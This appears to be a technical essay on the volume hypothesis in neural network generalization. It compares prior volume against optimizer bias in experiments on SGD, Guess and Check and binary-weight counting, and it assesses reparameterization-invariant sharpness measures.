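The estimator works on deep linear networks, where the true λ is known. Like our two-weight network, these multiply several weight matrices together without nonlinear units. Lau and colleagues found that, with γ = 1 and step sizes tuned to each range of model sizes, the estimates closely matched the theoretical values for networks with up to 100 million weights. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses deep linear networks to compare samplers, including how often each one ranks the coefficients in the right order. Samplers that adapt the step to each weight were less sensitive to the step size.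 For image classifiers and language models, nobody knows the true λ, so the estimates can't be checked this way.

Keeping γ constant, as the grokking paper advises, makes estimates comparable only if the networks' weights are on similar scales.

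## Which measure describes where training ends up

The scaling exponent often doesn't determine which of two regions is larger at the cutoffs researchers use, so we still need to choose a measure. Experiments on training can inform that choice, because a measure helps explain generalization only if training ends in each region about as often as the region's size under that measure predicts.

### Splitting the odds into volume and density

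Scherlis and Belrose turn this condition into an equation. Let μ0 be the distribution of the initial weights and μt the distribution of the weights after t steps, over many runs with different random starts. At each point θ, let f_t(θ) be the density of μt divided by the density of μ0, which is the factor by which training has raised or lowered the chance of being there. The probability that training ends in a region A is then

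P(A) = ∫_A f_t dμ0 = μ0(A) · avg_A(f_t)

where avg_A is the average over A, weighted by μ0. Dividing by the same expression for a region B and taking logarithms gives

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ0(A)/μ0(B)] + log [avg_A(f_t)/avg_B(f_t)]

The first term, the volume term, is the log ratio of the two prior masses, and the second is the density term. Before training, f_t equals one everywhere, so the density term is zero and the odds equal the ratio of prior masses.

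Suppose region A contains networks that generalize well, region B contains networks that generalize badly, and both fit the training data. Both must have low training loss because any working optimizer strongly favors low loss over high loss. The volume term depends only on the architecture, the initialization and the data, while the density term also depends on the optimizer. If A has 10^100 times the prior mass of B and the optimizer favors B by a factor of 10^20, the odds are 10^80 to one that training ends in A. If the optimizer instead favors B by a factor of 10^120, the odds are 10^20 to one that training ends in B. The volume hypothesis, as Scherlis and Belrose state this version of it, therefore requires the volume term to be larger than the density term even at the end of training.

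The equation also holds for other measures. Replacing μ0 with Lebesgue volume changes both terms but not their sum. The equation alone therefore can't determine which measure to use, but we can use it to judge them. A measure describes training well if the density term contributes little. The equation also requires that training never reach a region with zero size under the measure, which a uniform initialization on an interval can't guarantee.

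### Inside a basin and between basins

Scherlis and Belrose use a quadratic loss to show that training does not sample a single basin fairly. The weights start from a standard Gaussian and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After time t, the flow has multiplied the weights by exp(−Ht), where H is the Hessian, so their log density is −½·θᵀ·exp(2Ht)·θ plus a constant. Under the Gibbs distribution, the log density would instead be proportional to the loss, ½·θᵀHθ.

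With curvatures of 1 and 4, the points (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1) both have a loss of 0.02, so the Gibbs distribution makes them equally likely. After gradient flow for t = 1 from a standard normal distribution centered at the minimum, (0.2, 0) is about 2.6 million times as likely as (0, 0.1), because the flow shrinks displacements faster along the steeper direction.

Noise of equal strength in every direction eventually produces the Gibbs distribution, as in the Langevin argument for uniform volume. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that SGD would behave this way if its gradient noise were the same everywhere and in all directions. It would then sample each minimum in proportion to its evidence, a Bayesian quantity that combines fit and volume. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with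 a constant learning rate first moves toward the optimum, then bounces around it with a stationary distribution. The user can tune the covariance of this distribution to approximate a posterior, but it does not match one automatically.

In practice, SGD's noise is stronger in steep directions. If its strength is proportional to the curvature, the weights spread equally far in both directions of the example. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the point (0, 0.1) in the steep direction is about 4.5 times as likely as (0.2, 0), so the error is reversed.

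Scherlis and Belrose accept that training is unfair inside a basin and require fairness only between basins. Uneven noise can also make training unfair between basins. Suppose one weight has two equally deep minima with curvatures 1 and 4, separated by a barrier of height 0.1. In the quadratic approximation, the flat basin has twice the volume of the steep one. With noise at temperature 0.01 everywhere, the weight eventually spends about twice as much time in the flat basin. If the temperature is raised to 0.04 in the steep basin only, the ratio becomes roughly 7,000, because the weight escapes from the steep basin much more easily. Real training would rarely run long enough to reach this ratio, but the example shows that uneven noise can favor flat basins much more than their volume does.

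### How the optimizer's coordinates matter

Training in new coordinates is a different algorithm, even if we carry the initial distribution over correctly. The two-weight network y = w1·w2·x, with a target slope of 1, illustrates the difference. We draw both weights from a standard Gaussian restricted to positive values and train by gradient flow. We then compare two parts of the valley w1·w2 = 1. In part A, w1 lies between 0.8 and 1.25, and in part B, it lies between 2.4 and 3.75. A thin band around the valley has the same area in both parts.

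1. Gradient flow changes w1 at the rate −(w1·w2 − 1)·w2 and w2 at the rate −(w1·w2 − 1)·w1. The difference w1² − w2² therefore never changes.
2. This difference determines where each run ends. A run that starts at (2, 1) has a difference of 3 and ends at about (1.82, 0.55).
3. Training ends in part A if the initial difference is between −0.92 and 0.92, and in part B if it is between 5.6 and 14.0.
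4. If the software instead stores ln w1 and ln w2, gradient flow changes both logarithms at the same rate. The ratio w1/w2 now stays constant, so training ends in part A if the initial ratio is between 0.64 and 1.56, and in part B if it is between 5.8 and 14.1.

| Share of the valley | Part A | Part B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior mass of a thin band | 38% | 1.7% | 23 |
| Gradient flow in w1 and w2 | 57% | 1.2% | 46 |
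| Gradient flow in ln w1 and ln w2 | 28% | 6.4% | 4.3 |

Prior mass is the same in both sets of coordinates, so it can't match both results. For the ordinary weights, the volume term favors part A by a factor of 23 and the density term by a further factor of 2. For their logarithms, the density term reduces the ratio from 23 to 4.3. Uniform volume in w1 and w2 gives a ratio of 1, so the density term alone determines the final ratio. The difference doesn't matter in this network because every point of the valley computes the same function. In a larger network, the coordinates can affect which solution training finds, and different solutions can generalize differently.

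Weight normalization (w = s·v/‖v‖) has a similar effect. Doubling the length of v leaves the function unchanged, but gradient descent then rotates v a quarter as fast. Two networks that compute the same function at initialization can therefore train at different speeds.

Adam and other adaptive optimizers rescale the gradient for each weight as training proceeds, so no fixed change of coordinates describes them. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that these optimizers partly undo the architecture's uneven map from weights to functions. Simple functions would then lose some of their advantage in volume, which might explain why adaptive optimizers often generalize worse than SGD. Scherlis and Belrose also suggest that sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for flat basins, has the opposite effect. The paper does not test these conjectures.

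### SGD against function probabilities

The most direct comparison is in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by Mingard and colleagues, who trained the same network many times from different random starts and counted how often training ended at each function. They compared these frequencies with the probability of each function among networks with randomly drawn weights, keeping only those that fit the training data.

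The main experiment trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to label 10,000 images of handwritten digits as even or odd. The researchers treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows 2^100 functions, or about 10^30. They drew initial weights from a truncated Gaussian and stopped each run after the first pass through the data with no training errors. They measured each function's probability under a Gaussian prior, which doesn't require defining a basin boundary. They estimated this probability with a Gaussian process and collected a million samples from each method.

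The functions that SGD found had an average error of 1.88%, compared with 1.61% for the Gaussian process. SGD and the Gaussian process typically gave the common functions probabilities within a factor of ten of each other, and under each method a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. The functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's. An average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10^-30, so the volume term separates the common functions from an average one by far more than a factor of ten.

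This is the strongest evidence for the volume hypothesis in its function-probability form, but it covers only the common functions. A million runs cannot measure probabilities much below one in a million, so the researchers could only conjecture how often SGD reaches the many functions with high error. Another limitation is that the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that it therefore does not apply to practical ones.

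Mingard and colleagues found smaller effects of the optimizer. Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta all roughly matched the Bayesian probabilities, although Adam and Adagrad behaved more like each other than like the other two. With Adam and a classification loss, raising the number of examples per step from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. These differences matter in practice but are small compared with the gap between any of these networks and random guessing.

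The agreement weakened when the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels, which gave the data less structure. The optimizer's average error was then 13.4%, and the Gaussian process's was 5.8%. Functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the optimizer's. The researchers expected this because random labels shrink the differences in volume, which must be large to outweigh the optimizer's biases.

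### Drawing networks until one fits

Guess and Check uses no optimizer, and its measure is uniform volume inside the cube where every weight lies between −1 and 1. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the networks it finds generalize much like those trained with SGD, and that the architecture matters more than the optimizer.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small image classifiers, each fitted to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the two methods averaged nearly the same test accuracy, 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. But SGD reached 96.3% with Kaiming initialization, the usual practice, which scales the random weights to the size of each layer. They explain that large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then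 vanish, and SGD stops while the decision boundary is still close to the training images.

Changing the scale did not affect Guess and Check. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a layer by a positive number doesn't change how the network classifies an image. Among the networks that fit the training images, the share with good test accuracy is therefore the same in a cube from −0.2 to 0.2 as in one from −1 to 1. This makes the choice of boundary less arbitrary for classifiers. The volume term was also the same for both cubes, so any difference in SGD's results between them came from the density term.

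In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. Peleg and Hein conclude that, with so few examples, the networks that generalize well occupy a small part of the volume that fits the data.

Chiang and colleagues compared networks only at similar values of a normalized loss, because scaling up the weights of a network that makes no errors lowers its loss without changing its decisions. They normalized by the size of the weights in each layer. Peleg and Hein instead divide the network's output by its greatest sensitivity to changes in the input, which is closer to measuring the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Wider random networks have higher test accuracy than narrower ones at a fixed value of the first normalized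 loss, but lower accuracy at a fixed value of the second. So the choice of which networks to compare can reverse the result even when the measure is fixed.

Without normalization, the average accuracy of Guess and Check stayed about the same as networks became wider, while that of SGD improved. The probability that a random network fits the data also hardly changed with width. As networks became deeper, Guess and Check did worse, and the accuracy of SGD fell or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the improvement with width to SGD and the decline with depth to the architecture, but only for small data sets.

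Random sampling is too slow for larger training sets. A random guess at 32 yes-or-no labels gets them all right about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and each additional label doubles the expected number of attempts. Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 training images for digits and 24 for photographs.

### Estimating volumes with physics methods

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, studied larger data sets with molecular dynamics, a physics method that treats the weights like moving particles. They estimated the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance. Their entropy is the logarithm of that volume, so the measure is uniform volume in the stored weights. According to Pakman and colleagues, the volume at low training loss often peaked at test performance similar to or better than that of carefully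 tuned SGD. In one example, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough. In the 2026 journal version, the advantage is likewise more pronounced in narrower networks.

Uniform volume over continuous weights again needs a boundary. If the boundary is a cube, its size doesn't matter for classifiers without biases, but some of the networks in these experiments predicted numbers instead of classes. Multiplying a layer by a constant changes such predictions, so the size of the boundary can affect which solutions have the most volume.

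*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* applies the same approach to grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalizes. It reports an even larger advantage for high-volume solutions. It also argues that gradient-based optimizers can "cool" the weights too quickly and trap them in minima that don't generalize. In the equation, the volume term favors generalization here while the density term works against it, so the density term can help or hurt depending on the task.

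### Counting networks with binary weights

When each of a network's N weights can only be +1 or −1, counting networks among the 2^N possible ones is a natural measure and needs no boundary. Rescaling a layer would take the weights out of the allowed set. The count still depends on the architecture and the allowed values. If each weight in the two-weight network can be −1, 0 or 1, five of the nine settings give slope 0, compared with one of three settings for a single weight with the same allowed values.

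Nobody can list all the networks. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, calculate that checking one network per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years for just 100 binary weights. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, also from physics, to count how many networks make each number of training errors. Pakman and colleagues extended the approach to test accuracy:

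1. They start with the same estimated count for every combination of training and test accuracy.
2. A random walk repeatedly proposes to flip a few of the weights, in their case three to nine. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimated count, and accepts other moves with a probability equal to the old count divided by the new one.
3. After each step, the algorithm multiplies the estimated count of the current combination by a factor, which discourages the walk from returning.
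4. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the algorithm resets its record of visits and replaces the factor with its square root. It repeats this until the factor is almost one.

Mele and colleagues covered every possible number of errors, so they could scale the total to 2^N. Pakman and colleagues explored only training accuracies within five errors of perfect and a range of test accuracies about ten percentage points wide, chosen to include the peak. Their method gives ratios of counts but not absolute numbers, and the ratios are enough for the volume term. Even over this limited range, the longest run took 645 hours.

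The experiments used three networks, called base, deeper and wider, with 75,958, 76,282 and 151,862 weights respectively. Each training set had 30, 300 or 600 images from the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The first number in each cell of the table is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training set perfectly, which is about what a random draw from those networks would achieve. The second and third are the average test accuracies of networks trained with full-batch gradient descent and with SGD. All three are percentages.

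| Training images | Base (random / GD / SGD) | Deeper (random / GD / SGD) | Wider (random / GD / SGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 |
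| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

With 30 images, gradient descent beat a typical random network by 21 to 30 percentage points. With 600 images, the gap was 5 to 14 points. However, the gap to SGD grew slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six cases. Some of these changes are smaller than the variation between runs.

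The count of networks falls rapidly on either side of its peak, so gradient descent ended in regions that contain a tiny share of the networks that fit. In these experiments, the density term therefore outweighed the volume term. Part of the reason may be that the optimizer moved through a continuous space, while the measure counts binary networks. Pakman and colleagues trained with BinaryConnect, which updates continuous weights and uses only their signs to compute the output.

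### What the amount of data explains

Pakman and colleagues propose that the earlier results differ because of training set size. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and found that SGD did much better than random sampling, while Yang and colleagues used many more and found that the largest volumes did as well as SGD or better. Pakman and colleagues used sizes in between, and the gaps they found between SGD and random sampling mostly shrink as the training set grows. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern, with much closer agreement between SGD and function probabilities for 20,000 training images than for 1,000.

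I find this explanation plausible for the disagreement about accuracy, but it leaves several problems open. The gap had not closed at 600 images, and on MNIST the advantage of gradient descent shrank in percentage points but grew relative to the remaining errors. A typical random version of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors on MNIST as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

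The experiments differ in more than the amount of data. Peleg and Hein sampled continuous weights for two-class problems, while Pakman and colleagues counted settings of binary weights for ten-class problems. Random networks improved with width in five of the six comparisons in the table from Pakman and colleagues, but hardly changed in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Pakman and colleagues attribute the differences between their results and Peleg and Hein's to the networks and data sets used. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that, for matrix factorization (a simplified model that multiplies weight matrices together), Guess and Check generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

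Similar test accuracy is also weak evidence that training samples networks in proportion to volume. If the narrow-teacher result of Buzaglo and colleagues applies, networks that generalize badly become rare among those that fit the training data as the dataset grows, so even a method that doesn't sample in proportion to volume can reach good test accuracy. Comparing the probabilities of individual functions is a stricter test. In that test, 20% random labels broke the agreement even with 10,000 training images, so the amount of data was not the only factor.

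## Whether invariant measures predict generalization better

Dinh and colleagues argued that rescaling a network can change its flatness without changing its function. If this is the main reason flatness and volume predict generalization poorly, measures that rescaling doesn't change should predict it better. Researchers have mostly tested this with flatness, which takes much less computation to measure than volume.

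### How the corrections work

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, multiply a layer's curvature by the squared length of its weights:

κ_l = ‖w_l‖² · tr H_l

Here w_l denotes the weights of layer l, and H_l is the Hessian with respect to those weights. A small κ_l means a flat minimum. If we double the weights of layer l and halve those of the next layer, the squared length of w_l grows fourfold and the curvature falls to a quarter, so κ_l stays the same. In linear regression with squared error, the curvature doesn't depend on the weights, so κ_l is a constant times ‖w‖², the usual penalty on large weights. Petzka and colleagues developed the idea further in 2021 under the name relative flatness.

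Rescaling a single hidden unit still changes κ_l. In the network y = (a1·b1 + a2·b2)·x with all four weights equal to one, κ for the first layer is 4. Doubling a1 and halving b1 raises κ to 6.25 without changing the function. Petzka and colleagues therefore define another version, which sums wᵀHw over the units, where w is the vector of weights into each unit. In the example, this sum is 2 before and after the change.

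Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, correct a different measure, the worst increase in loss within a distance ρ of the trained weights. Their adaptive sharpness measures that distance relative to the size of each weight:

adaptive sharpness = max of L(w + ε) − L(w) over all ε with ‖ε/|w|‖ ≤ ρ

where ε/|w| divides each entry of ε by the size of the corresponding weight. Suppose a rescaling A turns w into Aw without changing the loss. A step Aε from Aw then has the same relative size as the step ε from w, and both steps lead to the same loss. The two maxima are therefore equal.

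Adaptive sharpness corresponds to uniform volume in the logarithms of the weights, because a small relative change in a weight is a small change in its logarithm. Rescaling a layer adds a constant to each logarithm, which leaves this volume unchanged even if the layers have different numbers of weights. But the valley is still infinitely long in these coordinates, and the region where weights are near zero also has infinite volume.

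In 2022 Jang and colleagues proposed information-geometric sharpness, which builds on the Fisher matrix. If we use the Fisher matrix F as the metric, the rule from Kristiadi and colleagues turns the trace of the Hessian H into tr(F⁻¹H). If F is invertible, smooth symmetries and changes of coordinates don't affect this number at a minimum. However, if the network also fits the data perfectly under squared error, then H = F and the trace equals the number of weights at every such minimum, so this simple form of the measure can't rank perfect fits.

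The table applies these measures to the network y = w1·w2·x. Its Fisher matrix is singular, so the last row uses the pseudoinverse.

| Measure | Slope 1 at (1, 1) | Slope 1 at (3, 1/3) | Slope 3 at (√3, √3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 9.1 | 6 |
| Relative flatness, either layer | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Adaptive sharpness (average case, small ρ, divided by ρ²/2) | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Fisher trace | 1 | 1 | 1 |

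All three corrections give both slope-1 networks the same value. Slope 3 is nine times as sharp as slope 1 under relative flatness and adaptive sharpness, but equally sharp under the Fisher trace.

### Symmetries that remain

Modern networks have more symmetries than the ReLU rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used. Normalization layers standardize the numbers passing through a network, so multiplying the weights just before such a layer by a positive number does not change the output. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that this does not change adaptive sharpness either.

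Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. If the classifier makes no training errors, scaling up its outputs lowers both the loss and the sharpness toward zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compute a version that divides the outputs for each example by their standard deviation.

Biases, the constants a network adds at each unit, have a shift symmetry as well as a scale symmetry. Kwon and colleagues note that removing the shift requires measuring changes to biases in absolute terms. They also add a small constant to each |w| for numerical stability, so the scale invariance is only approximate.

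Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, point to a larger gap in transformers, which compute attention scores from a product of two weight matrices, W_Q·W_Kᵀ. We can multiply W_Q by any invertible h-by-h matrix, where h is the number of columns, and cancel it in W_K without changing the product. Adaptive sharpness handles only the diagonal matrices, which account for h of the h² dimensions.

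Average-case adaptive sharpness can change even when a rotation of the weights leaves the score unchanged. For example, suppose q and k are vectors with two entries each, the score is q·k, and the loss is ½·(q·k − 1)². Starting from q = k = (1, 0), rotating both vectors by 45 degrees leaves the score at 1 but halves the average-case adaptive sharpness.

| Measure | Symmetries it removes | Symmetries it leaves |
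|---|---|---|
| Relative flatness, per layer | Rescaling of whole layers | Rescaling of single units, general attention symmetry |
| Relative flatness, per unit | Every rescaling of individual weights | General attention symmetry |
| Adaptive sharpness | Every rescaling of individual weights | Bias shifts (unless treated separately), general attention symmetry |
| Fisher trace | All smooth symmetries, if F has an inverse | None in principle, but a continuous symmetry makes F singular |

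Computation also limits which measures researchers can test. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) leaves out information-geometric sharpness because computing it was not feasible for the study's networks and data sets.

### Early tests on small images

In 2020 Jiang and colleagues trained many networks with different settings on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sharpness-based measures correlated most strongly with generalization among those Jiang's team tried. Kwon and colleagues add that sharpness scaled by the weights did better than unscaled sharpness. Dziugaite and colleagues objected that Jiang's protocol could hide cases where a measure fails.

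Petzka and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, LeNet5, on CIFAR-10 nine times in each of 16 setups, which combined four initializations with four batch sizes. The trace version of their measure, computed on the last hidden layer, had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalization error. They then rescaled the layers of every network by random factors between 5 and 25. The correlation stayed the same for their measure but became very weak for measures based on the Hessian alone.

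Kwon and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-10 with 625 combinations of four hyperparameters and kept the networks with training accuracy above 99%. They compared sharpness with the generalization gap, which is the loss on new data minus the training loss, using Kendall's τ. This statistic is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

| What varies | τ for ordinary sharpness | τ for adaptive sharpness |
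|---|---|---|
| All four settings | 0.174 | 0.636 |
| Batch size only | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Learning rate only | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Weight decay only | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Dropout rate only | 0.102 | −0.092 |

Most of the improvement comes from weight decay, as one would expect, since weight decay directly changes the size of the weights. For the other settings, the correction made little difference or made the prediction worse. Kwon and colleagues also chose the radius ρ separately for each measure to maximize its correlation with the generalization gap, so the correlations in both columns are probably overstated.

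### Tests on larger models

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on much larger models. They compared only networks with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training points, because changing either would change the loss landscape. In the table, a positive τ means that flatter networks tended to make fewer test errors. The vision transformers (ViTs) and the CLIP models classify images, and the BERT models predict whether one sentence follows from another. ImageNet-R and HANS are harder test sets that differ from the training data.

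| Networks | Test set | τ, normalized outputs | τ, raw outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 ViTs trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| 72 CLIP models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The same CLIP models | ImageNet-R | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The same BERT models | HANS (lexical part) | −0.09 | −0.24 |

These results use the worst loss within a radius of 0.002 for images and 0.0005 for text. The average loss within a radius did better for the 56 vision transformers, with τ between 0.42 and 0.46 after normalizing the outputs. But for transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, τ for the same measure was between −0.25 and −0.11.

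The most direct test of the correction is a controlled experiment on CIFAR-10, where Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers and kept those with at most 1% training error. Each range for the ResNets covers four radii:

| Type of sharpness (ResNet-18) | Uncorrected | Adaptive, raw outputs | Adaptive, normalized outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case, ℓ2 distance | 0.14 to 0.28 | −0.50 to −0.31 | −0.43 to 0.18 |
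| Worst case, ℓ2 distance | 0.17 to 0.25 | −0.42 to −0.17 | −0.52 to 0.19 |
| Average case, ℓ∞ distance | 0.16 to 0.28 | −0.53 to −0.20 | −0.46 to 0.18 |
| Worst case, ℓ∞ distance | 0.29 to 0.30 | −0.36 to 0.26 | −0.04 to 0.30 |

The uncorrected measures predicted test error weakly but consistently, while the coefficients for the corrected measures often had the wrong sign. For the vision transformers, all 48 coefficients were negative, with or without the correction.

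Andriushchenko and colleagues found a strong correlation between adaptive sharpness and generalization among ResNets that used the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), but it disappeared when they compared all the ResNets. They explain that adaptive sharpness mostly tracks training settings, especially the learning rate. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, higher learning rates led to flatter networks. A high learning rate often helps a network trained from scratch but can damage the features of a pre-trained model, which may be why flatter CLIP models did worse on ImageNet-R.

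### Replies since 2023

Da Silva, Dangel and Oore argue that the transformer results reflect an incomplete correction. They treat all equivalent weight settings as one point, then measure how the loss changes along geodesics, the curved counterparts of straight lines in the resulting space. A first-order approximation recovers the existing adaptive measures, so they keep higher-order terms. For large vision transformers and language models, they report a stronger correlation with generalization than they had seen before.

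This reply is reasonable for transformers, but ResNet-18 has no attention layers, so the attention symmetry cannot explain its results on CIFAR-10. Da Silva and colleagues say that adaptive sharpness works quite well on CIFAR-10 and for convolutional networks. This agrees with the results of Kwon and colleagues but not with the ResNet-18 table.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) gives a theoretical link between generalization and quotient flatness, which is the trace of the Hessian after removing the symmetries. If SGD with batch size B and learning rate η is stable at a solution that fits the data exactly, quotient flatness is at most 2B/η. This limits how quickly the network's output changes with its input, which bounds the error under further assumptions about the data. In a network with ten hidden units, the flatness limit held for all 11 stable combinations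 of B and η, but this experiment did not test whether flatter networks generalize better.

Quotient flatness also requires a metric on the space that remains. In the two-weight network, this space is the line of slopes. Ordinary distance between slopes gives a flatness of 1 at every slope, while distance between their logarithms gives 1 at slope 1 and 9 at slope 3. Both metrics are invariant under rescaling.

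*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) calls invariance necessary but not sufficient for studying correlations with generalization. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that classical sharpness does not reliably indicate generalization in the language model GPT-2, and that its correlation with the loss gap is strongly negative under the AdamW optimizer. Classical sharpness is not invariant, so this result doesn't test invariant measures. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combines sharpness with the size of the weights in a PAC-Bayes bound. Rescaling that lowers one often raises the other, so the combination is more robust to rescaling than sharpness alone.

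### What a null result shows

A measure that gives one function two different values can't predict generalization perfectly. Making the measure invariant removes this problem, but doesn't ensure that it ranks different functions correctly. The null results of Andriushchenko and colleagues show that invariance is not enough for prediction.

"A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization" uses diagonal linear networks to show that the most useful invariant measure depends on the data. In these networks, each coefficient β_i of a linear model is the product of two weights. Adaptive sharpness at small radii equals the sum of the |β_i|, the sum of the β_i², or the largest |β_i|, depending on how the perturbations are scaled and whether one takes the average or the worst case. All three are invariant, but they can rank solutions differently. For the solutions (1, 0, 0,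 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the sum of absolute values is lower for the first (1 versus 2), the sum of squares is 1 for both, and the largest value is lower for the second (0.5 versus 1). The sum of absolute values is the useful measure if the true model is sparse, meaning that most coefficients are zero. In an experiment with 200 such networks and a sparse target, its rank correlation with the test loss (Kendall's τ) was around 0.8. Nobody knows which version would suit real images or text.

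Invariance may still be useful despite the null results, since Petzka and colleagues' random rescaling ruined the uncorrected measures' predictions. But ordinary training doesn't rescale layers at random, so an uncorrected measure can still work for the networks it produces. The tests also concern flatness, and a corrected volume could do better, but after these results invariance alone is no reason to expect that it will.

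### Comparing volumes within one network

The safest comparison is between two minima of the same network, and it must use the same coordinates, measure, cutoff, sampling method and data that define the loss for both. This rules out measuring each minimum on its own training set when the sets differ in size. Rescaling one minimum can still change the ratio of the two volumes. To prevent this, we can first balance the layers of both networks, so that neighbouring layers have weights of equal norm, or use a measure that rescaling leaves unchanged.

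Comparing two checkpoints of one training run also keeps the architecture and the coordinates fixed. However, a checkpoint whose loss is above the loss cutoff has no low-loss region, so the choice of cutoff matters. A KL cutoff avoids this problem, but a larger volume may then mean only that a checkpoint has learned less.

Normalization layers also make it harder to compare volumes between checkpoints. Each gradient step on the weights before such a layer is perpendicular to those weights, so it lengthens them unless weight decay shortens them. If a layer's 100,000 weights all grow by 1%, the function stays the same, but every sampled radius in that layer also grows by 1%, which multiplies the estimated Lebesgue volume by about 10^432. The Gaussian mass of the whole region doesn't change, because the region contains every positive multiple of the layer's weights.

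### Comparing volumes between networks

Networks of different widths have different numbers of weights, so their Lebesgue volumes have different units. Dividing the log volume by the number of weights may seem to solve this, but it answers a different question. Take our image classifier with 100 hidden units and a wider version with 200, and suppose their regions need 10 and 8 bits per weight, where bits are the negative base-2 logarithm of the volume:

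| Hidden units | Weights | Bits per weight | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79,400 | 10 | 794,000 |
| 200 | 158,800 | 8 | 1,270,400 |

The wide network has the larger volume per weight, but the narrow network's total volume is larger by a factor of 2^476,400. Under Lebesgue measure, the ranking by total volume depends on the units. Measuring every weight in units 128 times smaller reduces the negative log2 volume by 7 bits per weight, to 238,200 bits for the narrow network and 158,800 for the wide one, so the wide network then has the larger total volume.

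Prior mass has no units, so its total is well defined for two networks of different widths, but the average per weight can mislead. If a region of a network with 1,000 weights takes 10,000 bits to specify, adding 1,000 unused weights leaves the total unchanged but halves the average from 10 bits to 5. The total determines how many random draws from the prior it would take, on average, to hit the region. It doesn't give the odds of training ending there rather than in a region of the other network, because training doesn't change a network's width. It is better to compute the ratio of good to bad solutions within each network and compare the two ratios.

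To compare architectures directly, EleutherAI sampled random networks with five activation functions (ReLU, GELU, tanh, sigmoid and Gaussian), one to five additional layers, and weight scales from about 0.3 to 3.2. For each setup, the researchers estimated the Gaussian mass of the star domain around the initial weights of 100 networks, using a KL cutoff. Earlier work had linked extra layers and larger weights to more complex functions, so they expected deeper networks and those with larger weights to have smaller volumes, but they did not observe this.

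The researchers also measured volumes while training the networks on modular addition. The volumes generally fell, but the final volumes did not seem well correlated with how the networks learned. ReLU and GELU networks had similar volumes, yet more of the GELU networks grokked. This comparison is cleaner than the one between depths because changing the activation function does not change the number of weights. EleutherAI concludes that a single number is unlikely to capture a network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some functions more easily than others.

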